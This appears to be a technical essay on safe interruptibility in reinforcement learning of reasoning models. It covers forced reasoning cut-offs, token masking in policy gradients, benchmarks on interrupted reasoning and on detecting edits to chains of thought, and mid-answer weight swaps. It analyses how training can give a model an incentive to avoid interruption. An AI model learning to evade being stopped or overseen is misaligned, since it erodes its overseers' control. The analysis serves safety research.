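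A program can also prolong the reasoning. When the model picks the closing tag, the program removes it and writes "Wait" instead, and the model carries on. This override depends on the model's choice, so it needs Langlois and Everitt's modified-action model:

P_A("Wait" | π, s) = π("Wait" | s) + π(closing tag | s).

A trainer who uses a policy gradient should then score the closing tag that the model picked, for the same reason as with the filter that slows a robot down. If the extra reasoning helps, training reinforces the attempt to stop, because the program turns that attempt into more reasoning. The model would then stop too early if the program were removed.

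A grammar bans tokens instead of choosing them. Suppose the output must be a data record, and the model gives probability 0.6 to "Sure", 0.3 to an opening brace and 0.1 to an opening bracket. The grammar forbids "Sure", and the software rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. In general,

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) for every permitted token a,

where Z(s) is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Z depends on the policy, so this isn't an interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense either, with one exception. Where the grammar permits only one token, P_A gives that token probability 1 whatever the policy is, and the ban becomes a forced token.

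The update has to use the rescaled probabilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about nucleus sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. A trainer who scores tokens with the original probabilities also changes the probability of tokens that the software had excluded. In the grammar example, an answer with a positive advantage would make "Sure" less likely and one with a negative advantage would make it more likely, although the model could not have written it. With the rescaled probabilities, the update does not directly make "Sure" more or less likely, so the model may well open with it again once the grammar is removed.

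Replacing a whole passage is harder to describe token by token, because text only grows in the token-level framing, and here the program removes tokens that the model has already written. The simplest solution is to treat the passage as one action, which the program replaces with another.

| Edit | Does it depend on what the model chose? | Description that fits | What a policy gradient should score |
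|---|---|---|---|
| Closing tag forced at a set point | no | interruption scheme | nothing at that step |
| "Wait" in place of the closing tag | yes | action-modification rule | the closing tag |
| Grammar with several legal tokens | yes | action-modification rule | the executed token, at its rescaled probability |
| Passage replaced because of its content | yes | action-modification rule over passages | the original passage |

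### One forced closing, followed through an update

A model working on 17 × 24 has written that 17 × 20 is 340 and has started 17 × 4 when a program forces the closing tag. The model then guesses 400 and gets a reward of 0. Three other answers to the same prompt reach 408, so the baseline is 0.75 and this answer's advantage is −0.75 before any division by length or standard deviation.

| Part of the text | Who chose it | Weight in the update |
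|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 is 340" and the start of the next step | the model | −0.75 |
| Closing tag | the program | masked |
| "The answer is 400" | the model | −0.75 |

Masking removes one token, the forced tag, from the sum. Without masking, training would make the model less likely to close its reasoning at that point if its guess was wrong, and more likely if the guess was right. The effect could be large, because the change training makes to a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. A forced tag to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 would get about ten times the change of a token it chose with probability 0.9.

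The correct first step still gets a penalty because earlier choices get credit or blame for everything that followed, as in the derivation for forced steps. This rule is reasonable here because the model's guess depended on how far it had got. If it had already written 408, the forced closing would have done no harm.

The rule also affects how the model reasons before anyone interrupts it. Suppose that a program closes the reasoning early in half of all answers, and that the model can work in two ways:

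| Way of working | Accuracy if closed early | Accuracy otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate first, then refine | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Work straight through | 30% | 100% | 65% |

Working straight through is better when no closings are forced. When closings are forced, a policy gradient moves the model towards estimating first, even if the trainer masks every closing tag. With token-level Q-learning, the model would still learn to work straight through, just as it still learned to give the long answer in the short-or-long example.

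After a forced closing, unlike a forced ending, the model still writes tokens that training can improve. Suppose training teaches the model to make better use of unfinished work, so that when it works straight through and is closed early, its accuracy rises from 30 to 70 per cent. The average accuracy of working straight through then rises to 85 per cent, and training favours that method again. Learning to answer well after an interruption can therefore weaken the incentive to avoid one.

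### Training on the forced token alone

Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, used almost the opposite mask. On a programming benchmark, their 14-billion-parameter model filled its 40,960-token context before finishing its reasoning 60 per cent of the time. They had the model generate reasoning on a large set of prompts, inserted the closing tag wherever the reasoning reached 30,000 tokens, and let the model answer from there. They then trained it on these texts by ordinary supervised learning, scoring only the closing tag and the token that ends the answer.

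| Benchmark | Score before → after | Unfinished reasoning before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 → 55.4 | 28.2% → 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 → 46.8 | 25.9% → 0.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 57.4 → 60.2 | 18.2% → 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 → 42.5 | 60.0% → 0.1% |

This training has no reward and doesn't score the reasoning before the tag, so it doesn't penalize that reasoning for what follows. The model therefore has no incentive to avoid the forced closing. It learns to make the program's choice itself, and once it does, the override changes almost nothing.

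That isn't safe interruptibility, because a safely interruptible model would keep reasoning past 30,000 tokens when nobody stopped it and more reasoning would help. Teknium and colleagues wanted the model to learn the limit, as a developer would if users faced the same one. Their scores also can't show how much stopping early would hurt a model with no token limit, because the 40,960-token limit cut off many of the original model's answers.

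### The same edit in the bandit framing

A bandit learner has no separate step for the forced tag, so one option is to treat the partial reasoning, the tag and the guess together as another answer. The probability of that answer under the policy includes the 0.001 for the tag, so an update on the answer also trains the model on the tag. The trainer can't mask the tag, because this framing doesn't divide the answer into tokens. Reweighting the answer to correct for the edit would multiply its weight by 0.001, leaving it with almost no effect on training.

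The other option is to treat the edit as noise in the reward. The arm is then the answer the model would have given without the edit, and its reward is lower when the program intervenes. That answer doesn't fully specify the arm, because what the model writes after a forced closing depends on where the closing came. A complete arm would also need a reply for each point at which the program might act. With 2,000 possible points, that makes 2,001 texts, so the "arm" is really a policy, as in the flight-booking example.

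### An edit or a message

An instruction to stop reasoning, whether in the prompt or in a user's turn, is an observation that the model can follow, question or ignore. Text placed in the model's own turn, such as a closing tag that ends its reasoning, replaces its actions. Orseau and Armstrong made the same distinction for the robot, whose designers treat the button press as an observation and the forced standing still as an override.

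A policy gradient handles text inserted into the model's turn the same way as a tool's output, since the trainer masks both. The difference between them matters more for what the model does next, because it has usually learned to treat text in its own turn as something it has already thought or decided.

Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of intervention in their benchmark on interruptible reasoning. Their main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 on three sets of maths problems and on LiveCodeBench. For each problem, they first recorded a model's full reasoning, then cut it at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its length and inserted one of three things:

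- **A hard stop** closes the reasoning. A stricter version also writes the beginning of the answer, such as the opening of a code block.
- **A time warning** asks the model to answer faster but lets it continue.
- **An update** corrects a detail of the problem, such as a number that the researchers had changed in the original question.

Only the hard stop is an interruption as the theorems define it. The time warning and the update have the content of messages, but in the main experiments the researchers inserted them into the model's own reasoning.

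Each intervention led to a characteristic failure. After a hard stop, the models tended to keep reasoning in the answer, which Wu and colleagues call *reasoning leakage*. Even the stricter version of the hard stop had little effect on programming tasks, because the models reasoned in code comments. After time warnings, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes gave up reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on the harder tasks fell by up to 30 per cent. The researchers call this *panic*, defined as closing the reasoning after using less than 1 per cent of the remaining token allowance. Updates caused the largest losses. About 80 per cent of the errors after updates involved *self-doubt*, in which the model questioned the correction and went back to the original problem.

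To counter self-doubt, the researchers followed each update inserted in the model's reasoning with a few sentences in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This was untrue, but accuracy recovered fully on the two easier sets of maths problems and partly on the harder tasks. Putting the update in a new user turn worked better than inserting it in the reasoning without these sentences, but slightly worse than inserting it with them. Formatting may explain some of that shortfall, since Qwen3 and Magistral often stopped following the expected format after a new turn.

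The benchmark measures how well models perform when interrupted, not whether they learn to avoid interruption, but Wu and colleagues suggest training on simulated interruptions next, with penalties for the three failures. Developers who did this with a policy gradient should also compare the model's uninterrupted reasoning before and after training, because the example with the two ways of working suggests that reasoning would change too.

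### Whether a model can tell who wrote its text

A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on its parameters and the preceding text. For the same text in its own turn, the model therefore computes the same probabilities whether it or a program wrote the words. It has no separate record of which words it chose, so at best it can estimate how likely it would have been to write that text.

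An unlikely word can still be strong evidence of tampering. Suppose programs replace one word in a thousand, choosing the replacement at random from a hundred words that include "scarf". The chance that a given word is a planted "scarf" is then one in 100,000. If the model itself would have written "scarf" there only one time in a million, the odds are about ten to one that a program planted it.

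Models make poor use of this evidence. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open-weight models answer simple factual questions while a program replaced every "the" they wrote with another word. This is an action-modification rule that the models had not been trained under. After a replacement, every model gave lower probabilities to its next few tokens than in a normal answer. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 per cent of answers became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and 1 to 46 per cent remarked on it. Fewer than one answer in a thousand stated that somebody had replaced a word. The models attributed the odd word to a typing error or the user's question, and one said it had been trying to be playful.

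Cetoli may overstate the result in describing the drop in probabilities as the model registering the change internally. An out-of-place word makes the text after it harder to predict, no matter who wrote the word. Cetoli also compared the probabilities of tokens after a replacement with the average for a clean answer, rather than with the same passage without the replacement.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the reasoning texts from four large open-weight models and warned the models that edits were possible. The models' accuracy at detecting edits was usually only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On two of the three sets of questions, most models couldn't reliably tell when the researchers had deleted the second half of their reasoning. Without a warning, the models did no better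 than chance. They were also about as good at spotting edits in other models' reasoning as in their own, which suggests that they notice oddities in the text rather than recognise their own work.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives some evidence that models do more than this. In its experiments, a model formed a representation of its intended topic while reading the question, and later compared its answer with that representation. When the researchers changed the representation to match text they had inserted, the model stopped reporting the insertion. They could also make the model disown an answer it had written. Such a comparison would detect a change of subject but probably not a paraphrase or a missing step, which would fit the poor results on subtler edits.

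Napa and colleagues expected the strongest commercial models to be better at noticing that their text had been altered, but couldn't test this because the companies don't let outsiders write into the models' reasoning. *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, found that this ability varied between models and between sets of questions, and that models rarely mentioned the changes unprompted.

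A model can learn to avoid edits without being able to detect them. The policy gradient makes choices less likely if they tend to lead to edits that lower the reward, whether or not the model notices those edits. Detection still matters because a model that recognised edited text could learn to behave differently after an edit, which would make experiments that rely on edits less informative.

### Pausing an answer and resuming it under newer weights

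Long answers hold up training, because in a simple system every machine waits for the slowest answer before the next update. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the system in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by saving unfinished answers and continuing them in a later training step, when the model has new weights.

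Later systems change the weights while the model is writing. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) interrupts every answer in progress when new weights arrive. The software recomputes the network's stored intermediate results for the text so far, and the new version writes the next token. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) loads new weights after every training step, so several versions may contribute to one long answer, with the oldest writing the earliest tokens.

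A pause alone isn't an interruption in the theorems' sense, since no other policy acts and the text doesn't show that time has passed. A change of weights part-way through an answer is an interruption if the agent is one fixed set of weights, because another policy then writes the rest of the answer. It isn't one if the agent is the network together with its training algorithm, as the theorems' infinite limit requires, because the agent has then only learned something between two tokens.

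When the model's weights are swapped part-way through an answer, no single version of the model writes the whole answer, but Fu and colleagues prove that a single policy could have written it. Texts of different lengths are always different states, so one can define a policy that follows the old version up to the change and the new version after it. Sampling from this policy gives the same result as swapping the weights.

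The trainer then needs to know which version wrote each token. If vₜ is the version that wrote token t, the token's weight in the update is

ρₜ = π_θ(yₜ | sₜ) / π_vₜ(yₜ | sₜ),

as *Li²SAO* (2026) sets out. The model being trained is π_θ, and the software saves the denominator when it generates the token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes using one such correction for all answers, whether or not the weights changed part-way, with each ratio capped at 2. In the bandit framing, the trainer could only use the product of all the ratios as a single weight for the answer.

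Saving the denominator also avoids a problem with calculating it later from the text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes reusing the old version's intermediate results after the weights change instead of recomputing them. The next token then depends on both the new weights and calculations made with the old ones, so neither version, given only the text, would have produced exactly the same probabilities.

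Fu and colleagues tested how much old data a 1.5-billion-parameter model can tolerate in training. Standard PPO clips updates around the policy that generated the data. Their "decoupled" version clips around a recent policy instead, and uses the policy that generated each token only to weight that token. The table shows scores on AIME 2024.

| Greatest permitted age of the data, in training steps | Standard PPO | Decoupled PPO |
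|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the decoupled version, scores stayed close to those with fresh data at limits of up to 8 steps. A full run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 14.8 hours instead of 41. The score of 23.3 is out of line with the scores for older data, and Fu and colleagues used a single random seed, so that run may have gone badly by chance. The experiment also varied the age of the data as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing weights within an answer.

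### When a change of weights gives a reason to avoid it

Early tokens get credit for the reward that the finished answer earns, even if another version wrote the rest. Suppose the old version completes a long answer correctly 70 per cent of the time, and new weights arrive during half of the long answers. What the model learns depends on how well the new version finishes them:

| Accuracy of the new version on answers it takes over | Average reward for long answers |
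|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 |
| 72% | 0.71 |
| 66% | 0.68 |
| 0%, as with a forced ending | 0.35 |

In the first case, the change doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't push the model towards or away from it. If the new version is slightly better, as one would hope during training, long answers get a small advantage because they are more likely to include a change of weights. If the new version handles the old version's reasoning badly, short answers get the advantage. A change that raised or lowered the reward of every answer equally would have no effect, because subtracting the baseline would cancel it.

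Weighting each token separately doesn't remove these incentives, just as it didn't remove the blame on "Let". A single weight for the complete answer would remove them, and this is the exact correction that *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) describes.

The exact correction is usually too noisy for long answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run in which the policy that generated the text and the one in training were very close, with a median divergence of 0.00022 per token on a logarithmic scale. If every token in a 10,000-token answer diverged by that much, the differences would add up to 2.2, enough to change the answer's weight by a factor of about nine. Developers therefore accept a small bias or avoid the problem, as the system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*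 (2026) does by finishing each small batch of answers before it loads new model weights.

How a system handles unfinished answers can matter more than the change of weights. *APRIL* (2025) describes starting more answers than a training step needs and pausing the rest once enough have finished. The system later resumes the paused answers, so slow solutions still contribute to training. If it deleted them, training would include long answers only when they finished in time, and the training data for problems that the model can solve only at length would be mostly failed short attempts.
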